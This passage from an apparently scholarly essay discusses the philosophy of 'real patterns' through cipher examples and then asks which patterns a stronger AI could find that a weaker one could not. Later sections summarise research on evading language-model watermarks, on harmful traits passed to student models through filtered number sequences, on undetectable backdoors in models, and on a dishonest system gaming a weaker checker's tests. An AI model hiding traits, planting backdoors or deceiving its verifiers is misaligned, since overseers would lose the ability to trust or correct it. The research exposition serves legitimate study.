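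Their definition uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity. K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data D when it may also read P. If K(D|P) is smaller than K(D), then P carries information about D. A pattern Q is dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

A pattern Q is dispensable for a data set D if there is a simpler pattern P such that someone who has P learns nothing more about D from Q. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one data set and is not dispensable for that data set.

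Suñé and Martínez illustrate this with three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 megabytes each. The data set is the three strings in a row, written twice. A1 is a real pattern in it, because knowing A1 saves 200 of the 600 megabytes needed to describe the whole. The pattern Q, which is A1 followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated noise, saves exactly as much as A1 but is twice as complex, so it is dispensable. A rule that simply preferred the shorter of two patterns would not work, because the first half of A2 is shorter than A1 but describes a different part of the data.

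By this definition, the AES key is a real pattern in the AES string, because it carries about 128 bits of information about the string and nothing much simpler could carry the same information. The ten hidden positions are a real pattern in the parity labels for the same reason. Nine of the ten are also a real pattern, up to a few bits of overhead. They supply about 68 of the 78 bits that identify the set, although a predictor that multiplies those nine inputs does no better than chance.

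The definition does not account for how much computation is required. The first half of the AES string almost certainly determines the key, so by both K and Shannon's measure, the key gives almost no additional information to someone who has that half. But any actual observer can compute the second half with the key and can only guess it without the key.

Suñé and Martínez also concede that any random string P counts as real if someone builds a data set of two copies of P. They conclude that such definitions are interesting only for data that come from the world, and leave open how to specify which data do. An AES string that a working machine produced seems to qualify, even though a person chose to produce it.

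### A device that physics allows

*Every Thing Must Go* (Ladyman and Ross, 2007) defends the view that science describes structures and not self-standing individual things. It defines a real pattern by two conditions. First, the pattern must be projectible. Second, it must have a model that carries information about some data D in an encoding with less "logical depth" than the bit map of D, and no physically possible device may be able to project D from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

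One thing projects another if the second can be calculated from the first. For example, the present positions and velocities of the planets, together with a theory of gravity, project their positions next year. Ladyman and Ross call a pattern projectible only if it supports such calculations for many unobserved cases, because otherwise a computer could project anything by storing the rule "given this input, print that output". Suñé and Martínez doubt that this requirement rules out stored answers, since a programmer could combine many inputs into one long input and store one long answer. They instead require that a very short, general-purpose program do the calculation, because such a program is too short to store the answer.

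The physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps a string's shortest program takes to print it. A record of a million coin tosses is shallow because its shortest program contains the digits and copies them out, and the string 0101… is shallow because a simple loop prints it. A deep string has a short program that must run for a long time. The state of a large Game of Life grid after a billion ticks is an example, if there is no faster way to compute it. Bennett wanted a measure that distinguishes systems capable of complex behaviour from those in which it has occurred. A lecture on Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, describes deep objects as carrying internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history.

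If the depth clause compares the time needed to reproduce the data, the AES generator's output fails it, because encrypting 7,813 blocks takes far longer than copying a stored list of the results. But on this reading almost every pattern fails. Any program that prints a million bits needs about a million steps to write them, and copying takes little more, so even 0101… has no description that runs much faster than its bit map.

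The clause can also compare the depths of two strings, the AES string and the text of its shortest known program, including the key. Running that program means carrying out all the encryption, which takes millions of steps. The program's text is about 8,000 bits long, and if no much shorter program prints it, its depth is only the few thousand steps needed to copy it out. The encoding is then shallower than the bit map, so the AES string passes. On this reading, though, the depth of a fully compressed encoding is about the same as its length, so depth adds nothing to the older test of compression.

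Suñé and Martínez replace depth with Kolmogorov complexity, which most of the philosophical literature uses, and note that the two measures agree in their examples. In their condensed version of Ladyman and Ross's definition, P is real if it carries information about some D and no simpler pattern is enough to compute D in full. The key, the hidden positions and the lost text all qualify. So does A1 with 200 megabytes of noise attached, because nothing simpler than 600 megabytes yields the full data set. Any informative string simpler than the whole data set passes in this way, which is why Suñé and Martínez wrote a new definition. Neither the condensed version nor the new definition refers to running time or physical devices, so whether a pattern is real no longer depends on physics, as it did for Ladyman and Ross.

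Ladyman and Ross wrote that a real pattern must be projectible "from a perspective that physics tells us could be physically occupied". In *Patterns All The Way Up*, a later restatement of the account, Ladyman explains that the account refers to perspectives because agents use scientific theories, and an agent cannot include a complete description of itself in its model. He adds that an agent needs internal states with which to compute and channels that bring it information about the system.

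The person who holds the AES key has such a perspective, so the AES string is real by this standard. For the ciphertext whose key is gone, the answer depends on what "could" covers. Someone could guess the right 128 bits without breaking any law of physics. An exhaustive search may be physically possible too. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a machine that erased one bit for each of the 2^128 keys would need about 10^18 joules, around 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. With 256-bit keys, the same calculation gives nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun will emit in its lifetime. Even then, a search is not strictly impossible, because computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid this energy requirement.

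If the lucky guesser counts, Ladyman and Ross agree with Dennett about all three cases. They disagree with him about rules that are slow to run. Suppose a short program prints a million bits after 2^1000 steps, and there is no faster way to get them. By Dennett's criterion, the bits contain a real pattern. By Ladyman and Ross's, they don't, because no physical device could run the program even if given it, so there is no perspective from which the program projects anything. The phrase "physically possible device" therefore sets a running bound but not a search bound.

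### Observers with limited resources

The measures in the previous section suggest a theory of existence, though none of them is one. On this theory, a pattern is real for a class of observers if someone in the class can extract it with a stated amount of computing and background knowledge. Among efficient observers, the AES string has a real pattern only for those who hold the key. The parity labels have a real pattern for anyone who can solve linear equations, but not for a learner limited to rough averages. Once the key is gone, the AES ciphertext has no real pattern for any efficient observer.

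Philosophers have long cared whether a machine can solve a problem in principle, but have often treated the time it takes as an engineering detail. The case for taking that time seriously comes largely from Aaronson's 2011 essay, which also supplied the earlier example of multiplying and factoring. Aaronson argues that the gap between polynomial and exponential time matters philosophically too. One of his examples is an imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. For conversations of only 1,000 bits, the table would need about 10^301 entries, while the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. A compact program that gave the same replies would be a different sort of thing, even though it would compute the same function.

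Aaronson also responds to the claim, made by some philosophers, that a waterfall plays chess because some interpretation maps the motions of its water onto the moves of a game. He asks how much computation the interpretation takes. If translating the waterfall's motions into chess moves is as hard as playing chess without the waterfall, the waterfall contributes nothing.

A similar test distinguishes the two ciphertexts. For a one-time pad, some choice of pad turns the surviving ciphertext into any text of the right length, so all the content comes from the pad. An AES key has only 128 bits, far too few to supply a 300,000-bit text, so if a key turns the ciphertext into English, the English was in the ciphertext. This version of the test counts bits rather than computational steps. It supports the absolute view more than the relative one, because no efficient observer can tell the two ciphertexts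 apart without the key.

Other philosophers include computational difficulty in the criterion for reality itself. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, adopts what he calls Dennett's Criterion, on which a large-scale object is a pattern whose reality depends on how useful the theories that include it are, especially for explanation and prediction. His example is a sealed box of fluid, a few centimetres across, containing about 10^24 atoms. A full atomic description takes about 6 × 10^24 numbers, while fluid dynamics uses a handful of smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature. Various features of the box would be impossible to calculate in practice without the theory of fluids, so Wallace counts fluids as real. The theory that the surviving ciphertext is encrypted English is true, but it isn't useful to anyone who lacks the key.

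Wallace does not conclude that fluids would cease to exist for an observer with more computing power. He recalls Dennett's aliens, who could predict a person's behavior by tracking every atom but would still miss something explanatory if they did not know that attributing beliefs gives much simpler predictions. A pattern's usefulness therefore doesn't depend only on computing power, since an observer who can compute with the full bit map still learns something from the shorter description.

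### Any pattern plus a remainder

McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, rejects every criterion proposed so far for distinguishing real patterns from nonreal ones. In his account, data are the sum of a pattern and noise, and any string of the same length as the data can be the pattern if the difference is counted as noise. A data set therefore has as many patterns as there are strings of its length, each with its own noise level.

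Scientists use several decompositions of the same data. Oceanographers measuring sea surface height find an ellipsoid about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also find broad hills and valleys, which they attribute to uneven gravity. The sea around Iceland, for example, is about 150 metres higher than the sea around Sri Lanka. At a finer scale, the Pacific end of the Panama Canal is about 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic end because of tides, currents, wind and differences in water density. Including the finer patterns makes the description longer and leaves less noise.

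McAllister sets two conditions on any criterion that separates real patterns from bogus ones. It must not assume that we already know which structures the world contains, and it must not rest on our own choices or conventions. He thinks Ladyman and Ross violate both. Their phrase "physically possible device" relies on current physics, and their depth comparison admits only the most economical pattern in each data set, which he calls a purely pragmatic choice. Suñé and Martínez object that the same comparison admits too many patterns. The two readings differ over whether a rival pattern must describe the data more economically or must be enough to compute all the data. The second reading is closer to Ladyman and Ross's definition, in which one thing projects another only if it determines the other completely.

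McAllister argues that prediction fails as a test of whether a pattern is real, because a pattern that stops holding in new data is still present in them, only with more noise. Calling it unreal would mean setting an arbitrary noise threshold. He also imagines a final data set of every observation ever made, in which the order of prediction and confirmation could no longer matter.

His argument against economy of description starts from an experiment with two patterns, a real one that some structure causes and a bogus one that nothing causes. At first the real pattern compresses the data best. We then rearrange the other causes at work until the bogus pattern compresses the new data better, although the structure still produces the real pattern. Economy of description would now pick out the bogus pattern as the real one.

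This argument is weaker than it looks. A short description almost never saves many bits by luck, so if the supposedly bogus pattern saves many bits in the new data, something must have produced it. In McAllister's story, whoever arranged the other causes to make the pattern fit produced it, so it is not bogus in the new data. The first pattern also remains real, because Suñé and Martínez require only that a pattern be indispensable for at least one data set.

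McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. The world causes a whole data set, so some set of causes must be responsible for each component, including what scientists discard as noise. For example, astronomers studying the spectra of stars ignored the lines added by ozone in the Earth's atmosphere, but decades later R. Elizabeth Griffin used those lines to study how ozone levels had changed. On this view, whether a pattern is real does not depend on computing power. The AES pattern is real, and so is any other string that someone subtracts from the same million bits.

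The one-time pad is a problem for this position. McAllister holds that whatever a structure causes bears a trace of it. The sender's text helped to cause the ciphertext, but the ciphertext alone carries no information about the text beyond its length. Subtracting the true text leaves the pad, but subtracting any other text of the same length leaves a string that is just as random. On McAllister's account, the true text and a false one are therefore equally real patterns in the ciphertext, although only the true one helped to produce it. Suñé and Martínez's condition handles this case better, because neither text makes the ciphertext any shorter to describe, so neither is a pattern in it. When the sender uses AES instead, the true text shortens the description from about 308,000 bits to about 8,000, while a false one of the same kind hardly shortens it.

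### When a regularity begins

The DES string of 1977 is awkward for the view that a pattern is real only if people can find it. On that view, the string's pattern would have begun to exist about twenty years after the string did, when exhaustive search became practical, even though no bit had changed. It would also have begun to exist at different times for people with different budgets, and immediately for anyone who found the key written down.

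A defender of the relative view can avoid this by naming the observer class instead of the date. The claim that the string has a pattern for observers who can run 2^56 trials was as true in 1977 as it is now, though the membership of that class has changed. This answer is consistent, but it gives up most of the original claim, because the classes then differ only in their ability to find a description, and every class that succeeds finds the same one. A search machine could recover the key because a DES key had produced the data, which had been true since 1977.

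Dennett's example of a chess-playing computer in the Game of Life points the same way. Engineers could build the computer out of gliders and other objects on a grid of about 10^13 cells, and program it to play chess against itself. With cells a millimetre wide, the grid would be about three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough away to see all of it would see only a haze. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess could predict much of what came next by working out good moves. Dennett describes such patterns as already there to pick up, and the guess makes them usable without creating them.

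The best argument against calling a pattern real if no possible agent can use it is that patterns were called real because they help predict and explain things, and this one can't. Dennett defended beliefs by how well they predict behaviour, and imagined Jones and Brown getting rich by betting on the patterns they saw. Nobody can predict the next block of a ciphertext whose key is lost well enough to profit from betting on it.

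What the argument excludes depends on who counts as a possible agent. If someone who has the key counts, then every short description that a device can run has a possible user, and the argument excludes only the rules that take 2^1000 steps. If the key holder doesn't count, the argument needs a reason why, since a key holder is as physically possible as anyone else. Perhaps the reason is that existing people lost the key, but then whether the pattern is real would again depend on whether someone kept the key.

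The AES ciphertext already differs from the one-time-pad ciphertext in what a successful decryption would prove, whether or not anyone ever finds the key. If someone produced a 128-bit key that turned the AES ciphertext into 125,000 characters of English, nobody could reasonably doubt that the key was right, because the chance that some wrong key would do this is less than one in 2^600,000. A million-bit pad that turned the other ciphertext into English would prove nothing, because such a pad exists for every text of that length.

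### Existence without extractability

On a middle view, whether a shorter description exists is a fact about the data, but whether anyone can extract it depends on their computing resources, prior knowledge and task (detecting the pattern, predicting with it or recovering it). The table applies this view to the cases so far.

| Data | Shorter description | Who can extract it |
|---|---|---|
| AES string | about 8,000 bits for a million | the key holder at once; anyone else after about 2^127 trials, as far as anyone knows |
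| Parity labels, no errors | 78 bits and a few lines of program for a million | anyone who solves about 1,000 linear equations |
| AES ciphertext, key destroyed | about 308,000 bits for a million | nobody without about 2^127 trials |
| One-time-pad ciphertext, pad destroyed | almost certainly none | nobody, with any amount of computing |
| Output of a short rule that needs 2^1000 steps | the rule | nobody, even with the rule in hand |

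This view accounts for the DES string and the difference between the two ciphertexts. On this view, a lost key still makes a pattern useless. But Dennett still disagrees with Ladyman and Ross about the last row of the table. Anyone who sides with Ladyman and Ross and denies that the slow rule is a real pattern makes existence depend on a resource after all. This dependence is milder than in the relative view, because physics sets the same limit for everyone, and a faster machine does not change it. McAllister would still object that the limit comes from current science. That objection has force if metaphysics has to come before science, which Ladyman and Ross deny.

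Defenders of the relative view can ask what the word "real" adds once we know that a short description exists and who can find it. Wallace raises a version of this question about his own criterion. A scientist who uses the fluid description and calls it real works no differently from a colleague who uses it without the label. Wallace responds by giving priority to the mathematics. The discovery that the equations for the atoms approximately contain the equations for a fluid is purely mathematical, though convenience partly determines which objects we then name in ordinary language. On this view, it is a mathematical fact that the key generates the AES string, whether or not anyone knows it, and the choice to speak of "a pattern" as a thing in the world matters less than it seemed to.

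Ladyman proposes real patterns as a criterion of existence for all of science, in place of Quine's rule that what exists is whatever our best theories refer to. He thinks anyone who fails to recognise patterns at larger scales is missing something about reality. But he also requires more of a pattern than compression. Scientists usually accept an object only when independent kinds of measurement agree on it, as they accepted atoms after several unrelated methods gave the same value for Avogadro's number. He faults the Game of Life as a model because its patterns appear in only one kind of data. A cipher's regularity also appears in only one kind of data once the key, the text and the machine are gone. By this standard, the regularity may be a real feature of one string without being something science should count among the things that exist.

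Which pattern is found can also depend on the observer when data are noisy. Dennett describes two people who predict the behaviour of a third, Ella, by attributing somewhat different beliefs to her. Each is right often enough to profit from bets and dismisses the misses as noise. They may disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself, and even her death need not show whose account was better overall. Dennett concluded that both patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact to decide between them, and that the choice would be up to the observer. The AES string leaves no such choice, because only one key fits it, and that key fits without error.

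## Patterns a stronger AI could find and a weaker one could not

Two AI systems can find different patterns in the same data because one can search for longer. How much the longer search helps depends on how quickly the computation needed to find a pattern grows as the pattern becomes more complicated.

### What extra computing power buys

Suppose two systems look for a parity of a few hidden bits among 1000 input bits by testing candidate sets one at a time. There are about 1.7 × 10^8 sets of three bits and 8.3 × 10^12 sets of five, about 50,000 times as many. A system with 50,000 times the computing power can therefore find five hidden bits in the time the other needs for three. In this range, each additional hidden bit multiplies the work by between 140 and 250. The two systems differ by degree, and the weaker one can close part of the gap by running longer or on better hardware.

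A cipher's designer can make the same advantage almost useless by using a longer key. A machine that tries 10^18 keys a second gets through about 3 × 10^25 keys in a year, enough to find any 84-bit key. A machine a million times faster gets through 3 × 10^31, enough to find any 104-bit key. The faster machine can search keys only 20 bits longer because 2^20 is about a million. If the key has 128 bits, it has about one chance in eleven million of finding it within the year. AES uses 14 rounds with a 256-bit key and 10 with a 128-bit key, so the longer key makes encryption about 40% more work and an exhaustive search 2^128 times longer.

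Parities behave like ciphers when the hidden set of bits is large. A parity over 40 bits takes 39 multiplications to compute, but a learner that tests one set at a time has more than 10^71 to try, and no realistic advantage in hardware would make that feasible. A better method would help, as Gaussian elimination does when the labels contain no errors. If a stronger AI discovered such a method first, it could share it in a few lines of code, and the weaker AI could then find new patterns of that kind by itself.

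### Gaps between neighbouring time limits

Nobody has proved that cryptographic gaps exist, but smaller gaps provably do. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that programs with more time can solve more problems. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved by a program in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but cannot be solved by any program that always finishes within n² steps.

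Their method builds such a question from the programs themselves. The input is the text of a program p, padded with blanks if it is short. The procedure runs p on this text for n² steps and gives the opposite of p's answer, so any program that always finishes within n² steps gives the wrong answer on its own text. Simulating p takes somewhat longer than running it, but the whole procedure fits within n³ steps.

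That theorem only guarantees a wrong answer on some inputs. The betting rule described earlier creates a gap in prediction. It needs only somewhat more time per bit than the programs it defeats, and a system that can run it predicts every bit. Such gaps would remain even if P equalled NP, but the cryptographic ones would disappear.

In the 1970s Ralph Merkle found a way for two people to agree on a secret in public. One of them publishes a million puzzles, each of which takes about a million steps to solve and contains a serial number and a key. The other picks a puzzle at random, solves it and announces its serial number. The two now share a key, after a few million steps at most. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle to solve, so she needs about 5 × 10^11 steps on average. She could keep up only with about half a million times their computing power. In 2009 Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody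 proved that schemes relying only on an ideal hash function cannot do much better, because an eavesdropper can always break them with roughly the square of the work that the two parties did.

### What the weaker system can do once told

A stronger system that has found a pattern can describe it to a weaker one. If each label is the parity of ten out of 1000 bits, the weaker system can compute any label once it is told the ten positions, which take 78 bits to specify. It can also check the claim on 30 examples, since a wrong set of positions has about one chance in a billion of fitting them all. The stronger system must not have seen those examples beforehand, because about 2 × 10^14 wrong sets fit any given 30 examples and a dishonest system could search for one of them.

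The weaker system cannot use the fact that the string is AES output unless it also has the 128-bit key. With the key, it can regenerate the string and confirm that every bit matches.

The stronger system might withhold the key. The weaker system can still test whether the stronger one can distinguish the string from random bits, just as a taster can prove that she can tell two drinks apart without explaining how. The weaker system discloses the first half of the string, then chooses at random whether to show the true next block or the results of 128 coin tosses. If it repeats this with later blocks, the stronger system has only about a one in a million chance of identifying 20 in a row correctly by guessing. If the stronger system succeeds, the weaker one has confirmed that the pattern exists without being able to use it.

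A third difficulty is that the rule itself may take too long to run. Suppose each answer takes 10^20 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second needs less than two minutes per answer, while one a million times slower needs about three years. The slower machine can copy the answers it receives but cannot produce new ones at a useful rate.

A weaker AI may not have to take a stronger one's answers on trust, because checking a calculation can take much less computation than doing it. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 10,000 rows and columns, takes about 10^12 multiplications by the schoolbook method. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found that a checker can instead multiply the two tables and the proposed answer by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes about 3 × 10^8 multiplications and catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so the chance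 of missing an error after 20 rounds is at most about one in a million. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how a weak computer can check a much broader range of calculations by questioning the machine that carried them out. Their method suits calculations that many processors could share.

The table sorts the cases by what the weaker system can do.

| Claim by the stronger system | Can the weaker system use it? | Can the weaker system check it? |
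|---|---|---|
| These ten positions determine the labels | yes, with nine multiplications per label | yes, on about 30 new examples |
| This is AES output, and here is the key | yes | yes, by running AES |
| This is AES output, but the key is secret | no | only that the other system can recognise it |
| This rule gives the answers in 10^20 steps each | no, except by asking for answers | often, if the other system supplies proofs |
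| These data contain no pattern | it can stop looking | no |

The weaker system most clearly has to take the last claim on trust. The stronger system can't pass on a failed search as evidence the way it can pass on a key, and Chaitin showed that there is in general no proof that a string is random. The weaker system couldn't distinguish a stronger one that found nothing from one that found a pattern and didn't report it.

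### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Many useful patterns cannot be reduced to a key or a short list of positions. Starting from only the rules of chess, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing 44 million games against itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the training procedure are both short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains almost no information. They consider that conclusion clearly wrong. What AlphaZero learned follows from the rules, but working it out takes an enormous amount of computation.

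Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find chess ideas in AlphaZero that people do not already have, and to teach them. They represented a candidate concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the activity along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with the activity along a line it considered and rejected, and looked for a direction that separated the two using as few of the network's internal units as possible.

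A direction that separates two lines of play might be an accident, so the researchers tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it. This version did not yet choose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Some of the eliminated ones may have been real ideas that the earlier version could not learn, but others were probably noise, and the test does not distinguish the two.

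Four grandmasters then worked on 36 to 48 puzzles each, based on the concepts that remained. They first tried some alone, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. These percentages fit 12 puzzles in each of the first and last rounds for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean that the total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

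Luck alone would produce a difference that large only a few percent of the time. But all four players received the same training, so the study cannot separate the effect of the concepts from the effects of practice with AlphaZero's general style or easier puzzles in the last round. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) conclude that machine-guided discovery and teaching are possible at the highest human level.

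The grandmasters learned from examples, without a rule in words. They could use what they learned with a human amount of calculation, so these concepts are closer to the parity's index set than to a rule that takes 10^20 steps. They were less able to check what they learned, because although a grandmaster who doubts AlphaZero's move can analyse it further or play it out, in a difficult position the final judgement usually comes from a stronger program. The selection of concepts also favoured those that can be used with limited calculation, since a concept that only AlphaZero's full search could exploit would probably have failed the test with the earlier version.

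### Watermarks that only a key holder can detect

A stronger AI has much less of an advantage when someone has deliberately hidden the pattern. In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir showed how to mark a language model's output so that nobody without a secret key can efficiently distinguish marked text from ordinary text, even after requesting many samples. Their construction assumes only that one-way functions exist. A language model normally picks each word at random according to probabilities it calculates. Their method replaces that randomness with the output of a pseudorandom function whose input is the preceding stretch of text, so changing a word in every stretch erases the mark.

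In 2024 Christ and Gunn made the watermark more robust with a pseudorandom code. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits so that a receiver can repair a damaged message. In a pseudorandom code, this redundancy is hidden from anyone without the key. The key is a long list of small sets of positions. In every codeword, the bits at each set of positions have even parity, apart from some deliberate random errors. A reader without the key has to find those sets, much as a learner has to find the hidden bits of a sparse parity.

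The language model's output follows the code without changing the model's probabilities. Suppose the text consists of bits, and the model gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. If the codeword's bit is 1, the program outputs 1 with 60% probability, and if the codeword's bit is 0, it always outputs 0. The codeword's bits look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, so to them the chance of a 1 is still 30%. The output matches the codeword 80% of the time. When the model is nearly certain of the next bit, the output matches the codeword only slightly more often than chance, so very predictable text cannot carry a mark.

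Suppose a text has 16,384 bits and the key contains 8,000 sets of 14 positions. If 10% of the bits differ from the codeword, because of the model's choices or later editing, each set still has even parity with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8^14, or about 52.2%. The key holder expects about 4,176 even sets, compared with 4,000 in unmarked text, a difference of about four standard deviations. Someone without the key would have about 2^160 possible sets of 14 positions to consider.

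Christ and Gunn let the number of positions in each set grow only with the logarithm of the text's length, because larger sets would make the signal too weak for the key holder to detect. Searching directly for the sets therefore takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than the time needed to find a small parity but slower than the exponential time needed to find an AES key. Their security proof rests on assumptions about learning parity with noise and related problems. A system with more computing power could break such a watermark if the designer chose a short code, but the designer could prevent this by choosing a longer one.

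Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song applied the same codes to images by choosing the random starting noise of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. They could hide 512 bits in an image so that they survived attempts at removal, or up to 2,500 bits if nobody tried to remove them. But Hanlin Zhang and colleagues had argued in 2023 that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark can be permanent. An attacker who can make small random changes and tell whether the result is still good can eventually remove the mark without detecting it.

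A weaker system given the key to a text watermark would learn the whole pattern, but it could also forge the watermark or remove it precisely. Owners therefore usually keep the key secret and report whether a text carries the watermark, and everyone else has to trust them or run blind tests.

### Traits passed on through meaningless data

Whether a learner can extract a hidden pattern can also depend on what it has in common with the model that produced the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed the language model GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the fresh copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

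Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had it produce number sequences and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from an ordinary model.

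Language models asked to inspect the sequences could not reliably identify the trait. The trait also usually did not pass between models with different starting weights, such as from GPT-4.1 nano to the open model Qwen2.5. This suggests that the pattern lies in how the numbers relate to a particular network, not in any meaning the numbers have.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let g be the gradient of a model's output on some input, which gives the direction in which the output rises fastest as the weights change. The teacher differs from the shared starting point by a small step d in its weights, so its output on that input differs by about g·d. A student at the same starting point that trains to match this output moves its weights by c(g·d)g, where c is a positive number. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's step is

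c(g·d)g·d = c(g·d)²,

which is never negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is. If the teacher's step made it fonder of owls, the student's move either has the same effect or, to a first approximation, none. A student with different starting weights has a different gradient, and the square disappears.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for a single small step of training. They also illustrated it with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, and only to match extra outputs of the teacher that were unrelated to digits. It still recognised more than half of the digits correctly, provided it began with the teacher's starting weights.

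A weaker model that has the shared weights can absorb a trait that a stronger model without them misses. But there is no proof that this pattern is hard to detect, as there is for a watermark, and a few inspectors' failure to find it is weak evidence that no one could. Anyone with a copy of the starting model can train it on the suspect data and see how its behaviour changes. Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to a small number of places in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving those places out of the training mostly prevented the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually did too.

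Inspecting a finished model can be even harder. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a feature in it that no efficient algorithm can detect.

### Whether different minds share concepts

A stronger AI's discoveries would be much easier to translate if different minds tended to form the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives several reasons to expect this. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have nearly the right candidates for a word's meaning. Researchers have also found apparent representations of human concepts in neural networks, and have merged separately trained models with some success.

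AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that regression on the network's internal activity could accurately predict the values of many human chess concepts. Many of these concepts became predictable at about the same point in training, when the program's knowledge of openings was also developing rapidly.

Wentworth and Lorell set out to prove when such agreement must occur. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities in its model that it does not observe directly. In a container of gas at equilibrium, X₁ and X₂ might be the detailed states of two separate regions, and the temperature would be a latent variable.

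Their theorem uses two conditions. A latent variable mediates between the observations if they are independent once its value is known. It is redundant if either observation alone determines it. The temperature of the gas approximately satisfies both conditions, since a measurement in either region gives the temperature, and the regions are independent once the temperature is known. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

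If Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's mediates between the observations X₁ and X₂, then Bob's determines Alice's. In the exact case, the proof is short. Alice's variable is redundant, meaning she can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone and get the same value. Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Alice's two calculations are independent too. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's variable leaves just one possible value for Alice's.

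The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because each trivially mediates between the two. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers any choice Bob might make, X₁ and X₂ must each determine her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

Small errors in the two conditions produce small errors in the conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always has the same majority, and on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By their theorem, the coin's bias then determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits.

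The theorem does not limit how much computation the translation takes. Wentworth and Lorell count one variable as a function of another if knowing the second leaves no entropy in the first, and entropy does not depend on computing time. RSA, the public-key cipher described earlier, shows how much this can matter. Suppose each observation contains the same number y between 0 and N − 1, plus its own noise. Bob's model draws y at random, while Alice's draws a number w at random and sets y to w^e mod N. Because RSA matches the values of w and y one-to-one, the two models make identical predictions.

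Both w and y are natural latents in this example, so each determines the other, as the theorem requires. Alice can compute y from w in a fraction of a second. If RSA is secure, Bob cannot feasibly compute w from y without the private key. If Alice told him that an outcome depends on whether w is even, he could do no better than guess, even though y determines the answer. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and they leave the hard work of matching words to variables to the agents.

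The other difficulty is that the theorem assumes the agents already agree on their predictions. The hidden set of a parity is a natural latent. If two batches contain 1,100 labelled examples each, either batch determines the set, and once the set is known the batches have nothing else in common. But a network that fails to learn the parity predicts every label as a coin toss, so its predictions differ from those of a learner that uses Gaussian elimination, and the theorem does not apply to the pair. For a parity, a 78-bit description of the hidden set would bring them into agreement. With AES output, the weaker agent could not even discover the disagreement, because no efficient test distinguishes its coin-toss predictions from the truth.

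The tolerance for small errors does not in general extend to this assumption. If it did, concepts would carry over in any domain where a stronger system predicts only slightly better than a weaker one. A related version of the theorem measures information by program length (Kolmogorov complexity). This version handles some disagreements better, but its measure also ignores running time.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the idea to interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents. Suppose a researcher finds activity in a network that mediates between two sets of die rolls and can be estimated from either set alone. That activity must then encode approximately the same information as the researcher's own concept of the die's bias. The researcher also needs a practical way to decode it, which the theorem does not guarantee. The regressions on AlphaZero's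 network show that a simple calculation was enough to recover many human concepts.

Translation in the other direction has less support. The chess study found a few AlphaZero concepts that grandmasters could learn, after filtering out nearly all the candidates. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited internal bandwidth to adopt natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that still connect one observation with another. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem, and a system with more capacity would be under less pressure to summarise.
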